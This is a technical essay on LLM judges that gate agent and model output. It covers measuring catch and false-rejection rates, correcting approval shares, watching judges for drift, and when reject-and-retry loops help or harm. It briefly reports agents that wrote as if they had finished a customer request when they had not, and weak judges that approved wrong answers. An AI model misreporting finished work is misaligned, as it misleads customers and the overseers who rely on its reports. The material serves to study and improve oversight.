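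The seeded runs ended with the agent promising to look into the matter and get back to the customer, so they were plainly unfinished. In the seven real failures the judge missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote as if it had settled the request. Thirteen runs is a small sample, but a drop in the catch rate from 88% to 46% is hard to dismiss. Real failures may often be harder to catch because a worker that makes a mistake usually produces something that looks finished.

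One way to test a gate is to plant faults copied from real work. In *Mubric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers, recorded what was wrong with the worse ones, and turned the recurring defects into 201 recipes for damaging a good answer. A second model checked that each planted defect made the answer worse. The team then used the defects that a rubric failed to penalize to improve that rubric. The resulting rubrics picked the better of two answers more often than rubrics from six other methods, beating the best of them by 7.5 percentage points. This suggests that copied faults expose real gaps, though it doesn't prove that a judge catches new faults at the same rate. For the financial summary, client complaints are the natural source of faults, because every wrong figure that got through can become a recipe for damaging other summaries.

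Seeded cases also need checking. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which the same length limit applied to the judges' one-word verdicts and to the paragraphs that other models wrote for them to judge. The limit cut off the wrong answer in every Turkish pair from one of the two writing models, and four separate checks missed the damage. As a result, the judges appeared to have one bias that they did not have, and the results distorted another that was real. In the class-diagram study, the team inspected 79 difficult mutants by hand and found that 10 were hardly worse than the originals, so a judge that passed them was arguably right.

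### How many cases are enough?

The judge of each step flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its actual rate of false rejections could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, a judge would flag none of 100 clean runs 2.5% of the time, which is the usual cut-off for a 95% confidence interval. In general, after *n* good cases with no rejections, the upper limit is the rate *x* for which (1 − *x*)ⁿ = 0.025.

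Even a false-rejection rate of a few percent matters when most work is good. Suppose 5% of runs are faulty and the judge catches 85.7% of them, its rate across all six faults. In 1,000 runs, it catches about 43 of the 50 faulty ones. If its false-rejection rate is 3.6%, it also rejects about 34 of the 950 good ones, so about 55% of its rejections are right. At the observed false-rejection rate of zero, all of them would be right.

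| Good cases tested, none rejected | Highest plausible false-rejection rate | Share of rejections that are right at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.6% | 28% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 55% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 92% |

The share of warnings that are right falls further as faults become rarer. For the strongest judge in the clinical study, Ghafouri calculates that 63% of warnings would be right if 5% of runs were faulty, and 25% if 1% were.

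The same arithmetic applies to bad cases. A gate that catches 20 out of 20 seeded faults may have a true catch rate as low as 83%. These limits hold only if the cases are independent. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises were four sentences repeated, so they are closer to four cases than to 50.

A test with twenty bad drafts is enough to expose a judge that approves everything, but it is too small to show that a gate is good enough for work where a 10% miss rate would be a disaster.

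### Labels on real work

Only people who know the task can judge how well the gate does on the work it really sees. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) documents Netflix's gate for recommendation explanations, which are one-line reasons for suggesting a title. The team started with about 900 explanations that trained raters had labelled, with a written reason for each failure. About 54% were failures, a far higher share than in live output, because measuring a catch rate takes many bad examples. When tuning the judge, the team gave the catch rate three times the weight of the approval rate on good work.

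They also measured how often the judge rejected a bad explanation for the same reason as the human rater. The pipeline passes the judge's reason back to the writer, so if the judge correctly rejects an explanation but gives the wrong reason, the writer fixes the wrong thing.

A team that samples live work should label approved drafts as well as rejected ones. It is tempting to look only at rejections, where the problems are, but every false approval is among the approved drafts. If the two groups get different sampling rates, the team must then weight the results. Suppose the gate from the first section reviews 1,000 summaries, approves 780 and rejects 220, and an analyst checks 100 of each:

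| | Bad in the sample | Estimated bad in the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (780) | 8 of 100 | 62 |
| Rejected (220) | 64 of 100 | 141 |

The estimated catch rate is 141 ÷ (141 + 62), or 69%, close to the true 70%. Without the weighting, it would be 64 ÷ 72, or 89%.

People make mistakes and disagree as well. In the class-diagram study, annotators gave the same initial label to only 65% of the judges' complaints, and another annotator settled the rest. Software can also corrupt a good label. Wahi describes an import script that marked a contract clause as compliant whenever certain text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment called it a violation. The script therefore recorded one agreement as compliant even though it lacked the required tax clauses. When the agent under test correctly reported the omission, the judge marked the report as an error, and the automatic optimizer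 removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

### Correcting the approval rate

The Rogan-Gladen formula from the first section, which Lee and colleagues use to estimate the true share of good work, follows from counting the two ways in which work gets approved. Let *g* be the true share of good work, *a* the approval rate on good work (1 minus the false-rejection rate), and *c* the catch rate. Approved work is either good work that the judge rightly passes or bad work that it misses:

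share approved = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × (1 − *c*)

Collecting the terms with *g* gives

share approved = *g* × (*a* + *c* − 1) + (1 − *c*)

and solving for *g* gives

*g* = (share approved + *c* − 1) ÷ (*a* + *c* − 1)

Suppose the gate approves 66% of all drafts, rejects 70% of bad ones and approves 90% of good ones. Then the share of drafts that are good is *g* = (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.6 = 0.6. Out of 100 drafts, the gate would approve 54 of the 60 good ones and 12 of the 40 bad ones, which adds up to the 66 observed approvals.

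The denominator is the judge's discrimination, which is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for a stub. If a judge is only slightly better than a stub, the denominator is small and magnifies every error in the other numbers. An error of 3 percentage points in the measured approval share shifts the estimate by 5 points when discrimination is 0.6, and by 30 points when it is 0.1.

For a judge with these two rates, the raw approval share is higher than the true share of good work when that share is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%. Lee and colleagues calculate that if such a judge approved 30% of a very large set, a team would need about 200 labelled cases to get a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide.

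The formula still works when the share of good work differs between the test set and live traffic, which is useful because test sets usually contain more bad work. But it assumes that the judge's two rates are the same in both places, and a catch rate measured on seeded faults may not hold for real ones. If the gate above caught 90% of seeded faults but only 70% of real ones, the team would calculate (0.66 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.70 and believe that 70% of its drafts were good, when only 60% were.

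### When the judge fails the test

The obvious response to a poor result is to rewrite the rubric. Wahi tried this over six rounds with a judge that rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5, and compared the judge's ratings with reference ratings in each round.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to counter leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
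| 3 | Upper limit on scores for code with memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Upper limit on scores for another kind of leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reason before the score instead of after it | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of better instructions had no effect. The sixth version kept the rubric and changed only the order of the output. According to Wahi, a model that gives the score first goes on to write a justification for it. A model may ignore instructions, but it has to write its output in the required order.

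The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Out of 54 directories, the number of matches in the six rounds was 25, 24, 25, 24, 23 and 28. The last change produced five more matches than the round before and three more than the original rubric, but each round was run only once, with one family of models. The drop in average error makes a real improvement more likely. People had rated only 15 of the directories. A model tuned to agree with those people rated the other 39, so most of the table measures one model's agreement with another.

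Tuning on a small set of cases can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The same judge matched 80% of the ratings on the 15 directories Wahi had used for tuning, and 51.9% on all 54. Some of that gap may come from the two kinds of label, but a team should still keep some cases out of tuning and report the result on those.

Netflix had more success with rewriting. Kong and colleagues showed a model the judge's errors, including rejections that were right for the wrong reason, and let it revise the rubric. Over eight random splits of the data, this raised the catch rate on held-out cases for the two criteria where the original rubric left room for improvement. On one of those criteria, a version given only the wrong labels, without the raters' reasons, made no progress. So rewriting a rubric may work when the raters' reasons are available, and Wahi's rounds don't rule that out.

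### Watching the gate after release

After release, most of the work has no labels, but a team can easily record the rejection rate. To notice a change, the team needs to know how much the rate varies when nothing is wrong. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) set normal ranges for several automatic validators by drawing 500 random batches of 200 files and taking the range that covered 98% of them. All the batches with planted validator faults fell outside at least one range. For a gate that normally rejects 22% of drafts, the equivalent range for a day with 100 drafts is roughly 13 to 32 rejections, so a day with none almost certainly means the gate is broken.

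A team that repeats a standard significance test after every new score will get too many false alarms. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, examined this common practice, in which a team looks for a change by comparing the judge's recent scores with human labels. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the overall chance grows as the tests are repeated. The procedure raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a running measure of evidence that keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit, however often the team checks it.

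When an alarm is real, either the work or the judge may have changed. A lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass could mean that the writer has got worse, which is how Kong and colleagues read it, or that the judge has become stricter. Li separates the two with an anchor set, a fixed collection of human-labelled items that the current judge keeps scoring alongside live work. The items never change, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. In tests with a real switch of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the work. After a switch to a stricter judging prompt, it identified the right cause in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and in all 240 on another. If the judge scores the anchors too rarely, its changed scores on live work can set off an alarm about the work first.

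A team can anticipate some changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the underlying model changes, with limits agreed in advance for each category of risk. For a gate, work with seeded faults and the same work without them are a natural choice for those tests.

A steady rejection rate does not prove that nothing is wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) gives the same warning about monitoring in general. Suppose the share of good summaries falls from 80% to 60% while the judge's catch rate falls from 70% to 40%. The gate still rejects 22 drafts in every 100, as before, but clients now receive 24 bad summaries instead of 6. If the catch rate fell because the judge changed, the anchor set should reveal it. If the writer has started making a new kind of mistake that the judge can't detect, results on the anchor set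 will look normal, and the team will find out only by having someone check a fresh sample of approved summaries.

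## Does rejecting and retrying improve the result?

Rejecting work can keep a bad result from going any further, and it can lead to a better one. The first benefit doesn't depend on the second, since holding back a wrong summary protects the client even if nobody ever fixes it. Sending the summary back for revision adds to that benefit only if the new version is better.

### Withholding bad work

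In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) measured the first benefit on its own. Language models played customer-service agents for a simulated shop, changing orders and issuing refunds in a database. The benchmark's hidden checker determined whether each episode had ended correctly. In 229 episodes, a judge then read the end of the conversation and could mark the episode incomplete. Agents could not repair a rejected episode.

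The judge rejected 83 of 137 failed episodes and 16 of 92 correct ones, for a catch rate of 61%, a false-rejection rate of 17% and a discrimination of 0.43. Its rejections cut false approvals from 57% to 21% of all episodes and raised the share of approved episodes that were correct from 41% to 61%.

The judge was the same model as the agent. It received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database. It added less than a cent to the cost of an episode. Many of the failures may have been obvious from the closing messages, as when an agent stops halfway through a request. In a small pilot with airline bookings, the judge again caught 61% of failed episodes (25 of 41), but it also rejected 7 of 17 correct ones, so discrimination fell to 0.20.

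In the shop, the gate prevented 83 false approvals but held up 16 correct episodes. That trade is worthwhile if a false approval does more than about a fifth as much harm as holding up a correct episode. Zhang and colleagues also compared the judge with putting the same effort into giving the agent a written plan for the task. If each false approval cost $2, the plan was worth slightly more per episode ($1.97 against $1.53). At $200, the judge was worth far more ($97 against $35). The calculation slightly overstates the judge's value because it counts a correct episode as a success even when the judge has withheld it.

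If the agent has already refunded the wrong order, rejecting the episode doesn't bring the money back. It only stops the pipeline from treating the job as done. A gate that reviews refunds has to come before the refund, just as a gate before the email step can hold a summary before it is sent.

Retrying can make things worse when an action may have gone through even though the agent received an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested agents in this situation. When the task was to activate a customer, an agent that simply retried duplicated the action in 20% of runs with mild faults and 72% with severe ones. Checking first whether the action had already happened cut these rates to 0% and 20%.

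The shop study also tested an evaluator that could have the agent's responses repaired during the episode. This roughly doubled the cost with no measurable benefit. The agent succeeded in 36.2% of episodes, compared with 37.9% with no evaluator, and false approvals barely changed. In this study, a judge that only withheld work was more useful than one that asked for repairs.

### Passing the correction on

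In *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), corrections did reach the next agent. The pipeline resembles the financial-summary example. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the result for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the researcher's output across 140 questions, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

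| Checks | Planted errors that survived | Reports with no surviving error | Quality score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% | 4.16 |
| One, after the last agent | 58.4% | 20.0% | 4.44 |
| One at every handoff, with corrections passed on | 16.2% | 68.6% | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The experiment can't show this, because the checks at the handoffs both came earlier and passed on corrections. The check at the end could detect errors but not correct them, so it could hardly have lowered the number that survived. The 2.3-point difference between the first two rows is probably variation between runs. The experiment lacked a version in which the final check sent the report back with the right figures.

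Other measurements in the paper do suggest that early checks have an advantage, because errors get harder to find as they move through the pipeline. For example, a wrong cost figure turns into a wrong growth rate, and then into a sentence about cost pressures. In a version of the pipeline built on GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, a numeric check with access to the right figures found 91.9% of the planted errors in the researcher's output and still found 67.1% in the final report. GPT-4o, judging without the filings, found 72.0% and 50.9% respectively.

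The gates in the table were ordinary code that compared numbers with reference values, not model judges, and only 1 of their 266 interventions was mistaken. Few real pipelines have a reference value for every figure, and a pipeline that did could insert the values directly. The fall to 16.2% is therefore best read as what a nearly perfect gate can achieve when an agent receives its corrections and can use them.

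Even then, in 87 of the 266 cases the next agent removed the wrong figure without inserting the correction, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute the lower quality score to these gaps. A client would usually prefer a missing figure to a wrong one, but a gate that checks only whether the wrong figure is gone will approve the report whether the figure was corrected or just deleted.

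The first gate caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. Every error in this experiment entered just before the first gate, but real analysts and writers make mistakes of their own, so the result doesn't show that one early gate is enough.

### What each rejection led to

Tanveer's experiment on 100 olympiad problems followed every rejection by a model judge to its result. The worker, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three judges then reviewed the same 100 solutions:

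- the worker's own model (self-review)
- gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from another family
- Llama-3.1-8B, a small 2024 model that can solve almost none of these problems

After a rejection, the worker received the criticism and revised its solution once. The revised answer was final, so no judge reviewed it. Because all the answers were numbers, ordinary code could grade them.

| | No review | Self-review | Other family | Weak judge |
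|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 52% | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Catch rate | – | 85% | 56% | 4% |
| False-rejection rate | – | 35% | 2% | 0% |
| Discrimination | – | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Tokens per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

The judge from another family raised accuracy by 12 points, even though some of its reviews came back empty and counted as approvals. This gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005). The 6-point gain from self-review could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two judges. The weak judge changed none of the 100 final answers and doubled the cost. It tended to restate the solution in polished language and mark it correct. In one case it approved an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133.

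Self-review caught the most errors, and it and the judge from another model family told good work from bad almost equally well. They differed in what happened after they rejected work.

| Result of the rejection | Self-review | Other family | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 (15%) | 12 (43%) | 0 |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 (5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 (15%) | 3 (11%) | 2 |
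| Right answer stayed the same | 15 (25%) | 1 (4%) | 0 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 (39%) | 12 (43%) | 0 |
| Total rejections | 59 | 28 | 2 |

Self-review rejected 18 correct answers. The worker kept its original answer in 15 of those cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. In one of the three, the worker had correctly answered 17. The judge claimed, citing a theorem about circles, that the number must be smaller, and the worker changed it to 7. If the worker had changed all 18 answers and got them all wrong, final accuracy would have been 43%, well below the result with no review.

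The same counts show that the best judge can differ between the two benefits of a rejection. Suppose the pipeline held every rejected answer instead of asking for a revision.

| Judge | What happens to rejected answers | Correct answers released | Wrong answers released | Held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Revised once, then released | 58 | 42 | 0 |
| Self-review | Held | 34 | 7 | 59 |
| Other family | Revised once, then released | 64 | 36 | 0 |
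| Other family | Held | 51 | 21 | 28 |

Retrying rejected answers has worked better with the judge from another model family than with self-review. If rejected answers are withheld instead, self-review lets through a third as many wrong answers as the other judge but also holds back 17 more correct ones. Self-review is then the better filter if letting through a wrong answer does more than about 1.2 times as much harm as withholding a correct one.

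These results come from one worker, one set of problems and one round of revision. Tanveer also did not have the worker retry without criticism, so some of the 12 repairs might have happened anyway.

### Most revisions can be wrong while accuracy rises

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) reports that when a model changed an answer, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. That seems hard to reconcile with a 12-point gain. The range covers 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method. The models were Llama 3.2 1B, from 2024, and four from 2025. In some tests a model reviewed its own answer, and in others three agents read one another's answers and revised their own.

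Tanveer's figures are similar. After the judge from another model family rejected answers, 12 of the 24 changed answers (50%) were wrong. After self-review, 26 of 35 (74%) were wrong. Accuracy still rose because most of the rejected answers had already been wrong, and replacing one wrong answer with another wastes tokens but doesn't lower accuracy.

The same thing happened in Nilayam and colleagues' data. GPT-4.1 debating competition mathematics got 84% of its changed answers wrong, but its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%, though part of that gain may come from agents converging on a majority answer. Llama 3.2 1B got 94% of its changed answers wrong on school mathematics, and its accuracy fell from 42% to 33%.

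The effect on accuracy depends on how many of the changed answers had been right. The paper's figure for this, under 2% of changes, doesn't fit its other results. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed about 22% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. That alone should have raised accuracy by about 7 points. Accuracy instead fell by 2 points, so the model must have replaced correct answers with wrong ones on about 9% of the questions.

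Nilayam and colleagues also count any change of answer as a "detection", whether the model found a fault, recalculated or only formatted the answer differently. Their range is therefore a warning about how often revisions fail, but weak evidence of how often a judge's rejections are right.

### Can a model correct its own work?

The best-known negative result comes from older models. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to review their own answers and try again, with no outside information. On school mathematics, the August 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 95.5% accuracy to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions, where the wrong options were plausible enough that it switched away from correct answers.

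Earlier papers had reported gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of those gains came from using the correct answers to decide when to stop, so that the models revised only wrong answers. Under that rule, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose to 97.5% and GPT-3.5's rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. This was equivalent to a review gate whose judge had a catch rate of 100% and no false rejections. The models could often produce a better answer when told that theirs was wrong, but they could not reliably tell which of their answers were wrong.

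Another reported gain, on a constrained writing task, came from a weak first prompt. The feedback gave the model requirements that the original instructions had left vague. When Huang and colleagues put those requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. If a judge flags the same problem in every draft, the team should probably address it in the worker's instructions before adding retries.

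By 2026 the picture had become more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, several of them from 2024. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. In the rest it mostly helped, sometimes by more than 25 points. Zhang explains the variation with a short formula:

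change in accuracy = share wrong × recovery rate − share right × harm rate

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Two Llama 3.1 models from 2024 show why the starting point matters.

| | Right at first | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
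| Llama-3.1-70B, reading test | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller one was far more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it still gained a great deal because it had few right answers to begin with. The more answers a model already gets right, the smaller the share a retry loop can spoil before it does more harm than good. On the reading test, prompts that pushed harder for a change of answer increased new errors more than corrections.

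The type of task also makes a large difference. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The clearest gains were on logic puzzles in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Self-correction removed about 66% of the errors on average, and at most 2.1% of any model's answers went from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

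On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model corrected 12.75% of its answers when revising but made 13.25% wrong, so its accuracy fell slightly. Across the tasks in that benchmark, gains were larger where answers were easier to verify (correlation 0.65). Film recommendation was among the tasks with little or no gain. The exact correlation deserves some caution because language models rated how verifiable each task was.

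Checking is even easier when the worker can run its work. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. They rebuilt the state in which each agent first had a complete solution, graded it, and compared the grade with the agent's own checks, such as running tests or inspecting files.

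The agents caught 61% of their wrong solutions, passed about 90% of their correct ones, and repaired about half of the errors they caught. Accuracy rose by 25 points on average between the first complete solution and the last. Some of that rise may come from other work the agents did in between, but the result is still far better than the losses of 2023. These agents reviewed their own work, as GPT-4 had, but a failed test gave them information that rereading an answer doesn't. Passing the checks was still weak evidence of success, as only 52% of the solutions that passed were correct. This was partly because most first attempts were wrong.

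### Does the worker use the criticism?

A correct rejection doesn't improve the result if the worker returns the same answer. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organizing review on 4,181 olympiad problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. In the first, a reviewer sent its advice to a separate solver. In the second, three agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

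| | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86% | 64% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 34% | 94% |
| Useful criticism that led to a repair | 5% | 29% |
| Right answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was right more often but helped less, because the solver usually kept its old answer. Accuracy fell to 82.5% when the solver was required to acknowledge the criticism, which it could do without changing its answer. When the criticism went directly into the solver's working context instead, accuracy was 86.3%. The two designs differ in several other ways, so we can't conclude from the table that the result depends only on whether the solver acts on the criticism.

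When criticism is hard to ignore, the worker also follows more of the judge's mistakes, as the fourth row shows. In Tanveer's self-review, the worker avoided most of the damage by ignoring most false alarms. A team should therefore know its judge's false-rejection rate before it tells the worker to address every objection.

Criticism also has to work better than a plain retry, since a model that tries again may succeed by luck. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao et al., 2026) compared the two using three models on two sets of web tasks. All versions shared the same first attempt. After a failure, one version retried with no memory of it, while the others received notes about what had gone wrong. Reflexion, the best-known method of this kind, has the agent write a reflection on its failure. It solved more tasks than the plain retry in four of six settings and fewer in the other two. On a shopping site,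 reflections raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate within six attempts from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%.

Notes about a failed attempt can hurt because they may blame the wrong cause. In one shopping task, the agent with notes failed all six attempts, while the one without them chose a different product and succeeded on its second. The benchmark determined whether an attempt had failed, so these results show the effect of the notes separately from the accuracy of the rejections. They suggest that a reviewer should state what is wrong with the work and be cautious about explaining why.

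*When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) traces a spreadsheet task in which GPT-5.4 mini had to write a middle initial in a cell. The model first tried to finish with a formula that had no computed value, which counts as an empty cell. A verifier that could inspect the saved file rejected this version and told the model what was wrong. The verifier also rejected the second version, which left the cell empty. The third was correct. Without the verifier, the model stopped at the formula and failed. The worker used 47,114 tokens in the run with the verifier and 25,732 in the run without it, so in this case rejection helped by making the model do more work.

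*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) gave models equally specific feedback while they were still reasoning. Ordinary code checked each equation as the model wrote it. When the two sides didn't match, the code interrupted with their values and prompted the model to redo the line, without supplying the right result. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 5.6 points for three models, while token use rose by 6% to 7%.

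All the improvement was in answers where the check found a fault, and these improved by 6 to 10 points. For the largest model, about 82% of the net gain came from problems it otherwise solved in one to three of four attempts. Pointing out a wrong line helped less on problems it never solved, as one would expect if the model lacked the method. Problems it always solved left little room for improvement.

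Some workers don't use all their chances to retry. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), agents received feedback and could submit each task up to three times. One agent passed 57.7% of tasks on its first submission, and the two retries added only 3.7 points. Another 28.9% of its runs failed before it had used all three submissions.

### When a retry helps, does nothing or harms

Zhang's formula assumes that the model revises every answer. A gate sends back only what it rejects, so its two error rates enter the calculation:

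change in good work = bad work × catch rate × repair rate − good work × false-rejection rate × damage rate

The repair rate is the share of rejected bad work that the worker fixes, and the damage rate is the share of rejected good work that the worker breaks. For Tanveer's judge from another family, the first term is 48 × 27/48 × 12/27 = 12 and the second is zero. For self-review, the two terms are 9 and 3.

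Suppose the judge reviews the 100 financial summaries with its usual 70% catch rate and 10% false-rejection rate. Suppose also that the writer repairs half of the bad drafts it gets back and spoils 30% of the good ones. Both assumptions are close to figures in the studies above.

| Situation | Drafts repaired | Drafts spoiled | Change in good drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 drafts are bad | 7.0 | 2.4 | +4.6 |
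| 5 of 100 are bad | 1.8 | 2.9 | −1.1 |
| 20 are bad, but the writer lacks the right filing | 0 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 20 are bad, and the judge rejects 35% of good drafts | 7.0 | 8.4 | −1.4 |
| 20 are bad, and a stub approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these rates, one retry helps only if more than about 8% of first drafts are bad. As a worker improves, its share of bad drafts can fall below that level without anyone noticing, and retries that used to help will then make the results worse. In the third row (the wrong-year case), a retry can only make the result worse.

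A retry loop can also leave the results unchanged, even with a real model in it. In Zhang's study, OLMo-3-7B reviewed its own answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems. The same 533 answers were right before and after the review, so it corrected none of the 60% that were wrong. The model explicitly decided to keep its answer in 869 cases, and the code kept the answer by default in another 432.

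Even a helpful retry can undo some of the protection that rejection gave. In the first row of the table, if the pipeline held every draft the judge rejected, clients would receive 6 bad drafts and wait for the 22 rejected ones. If it sent out the revised drafts without another review, clients would receive about 15 bad drafts, made up of the same 6, 7 that the writer failed to repair, and about 2 that it spoiled. That is fewer than the 20 they would receive with no gate, but more than twice as many as if the pipeline held the rejected drafts.

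## How many retries should a gate allow?

A gate that reviews every revision can reject them all, so the loop needs a rule for stopping. The simplest rule is to retry until the judge approves. Each attempt takes little compute and every task eventually gets a result, but an approval on the fifth attempt may be worth much less than one on the first.

### When every attempt has the same chance

Suppose the worker starts afresh each time, without any criticism, so the attempts are independent. Let *p* be the chance that a draft is good, *a*, as before, the approval rate on good drafts, and *b* the approval rate on bad ones (1 minus the catch rate). Each attempt can end in three ways:

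- a good draft is approved, with probability *pa*
- a bad draft is approved, with probability (1 − *p*)*b*
- the judge rejects the draft, with the remaining probability

Only a rejection leads to another attempt, and the next attempt has the same three probabilities. So whichever attempt finally passes, the chance that it is good is the same:

share of approved work that is good = *pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

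The number of attempts affects only how many tasks end in an approval and doesn't appear in the formula. In the financial-summary example, *p* is 0.8, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3. The gate approves a draft for 78% of tasks within one attempt, 95% within two and 99% within three. In each case, 92% of the approved drafts are good.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that this result is exact under these assumptions. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) derives the same formula for the share of approved work that is wrong, and extends it to pipelines with a gate at every step. If five steps each have a loop like the one above, and a mistake in any step spoils the final output, then 33% of final outputs are bad (1 − 0.923⁵), even though a judge approved every step.

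### When some tasks are harder than others

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so retries can help less than a model's average success rate suggests. Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, solves the average problem in one mathematics benchmark 27% of the time. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one right answer for 96% of them. Iyengar calculates from the model's success rate on each problem that the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of them. Current models are uneven too. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra work through chains of 16 arithmetic steps on very large numbers. It got about 5% of steps wrong overall, but the rate varied so sharply from one point to another that a single error rate did not describe the data.

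Suppose, then, that half of all tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of a good draft, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The judge approves 95% of good drafts and 25% of bad ones. Out of 100 tasks, this is what each attempt adds:

| Attempt | Tasks that reach it | Good drafts approved | Bad drafts approved | Share of these approvals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 47.5 | 12.5 | 79% |
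| 2 | 40 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 52% |
| 3 | 24 | 2.8 | 5.2 | 35% |
| 4 | 16 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 31% |
| All attempts, without limit | – | 63.4 | 36.6 | 63% |

With one attempt, the gate delivers 60% of tasks, and 79% of those are good. With no limit, it delivers all of them, but 63% are good. The judge is as accurate on the fourth attempt as on the first, but most of the easy tasks have passed by then. After one rejection, 85% of the remaining tasks are hard, and after two, 97% are.

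The same effect occurs when people collect model-written solutions as training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the formula above and warns that sampling very deeply lets in more solutions to problems the model rarely solves, and those solutions are the most likely to be wrong.

The better policy depends on how much harm a false approval does. Removing the limit adds about 16 good results and 24 bad ones. If an undelivered task is worth nothing and computing is free, removing the limit is worthwhile only when the harm from a false approval is less than two-thirds of the value of a good result. Dividing the good results each attempt adds by the bad ones gives the threshold for that attempt. The second attempt is worth making if the harm is less than 1.07 times the value of a good result, and the third if it is less than 0.54 times. Above 3.8 times, even the first attempt does more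 harm than good, and the pipeline should not run without a better worker or a better gate.

Computing cost gives a team little reason to limit retries, because even with no limit the loop averages only about 2.1 attempts per task.

### The limit on resampling

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on short programming problems. Their gate was the unit tests supplied with each problem, and they used a much larger set of hidden tests to determine which programs were really correct. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier and include Llama 3.1, Code Llama and GPT-4o.

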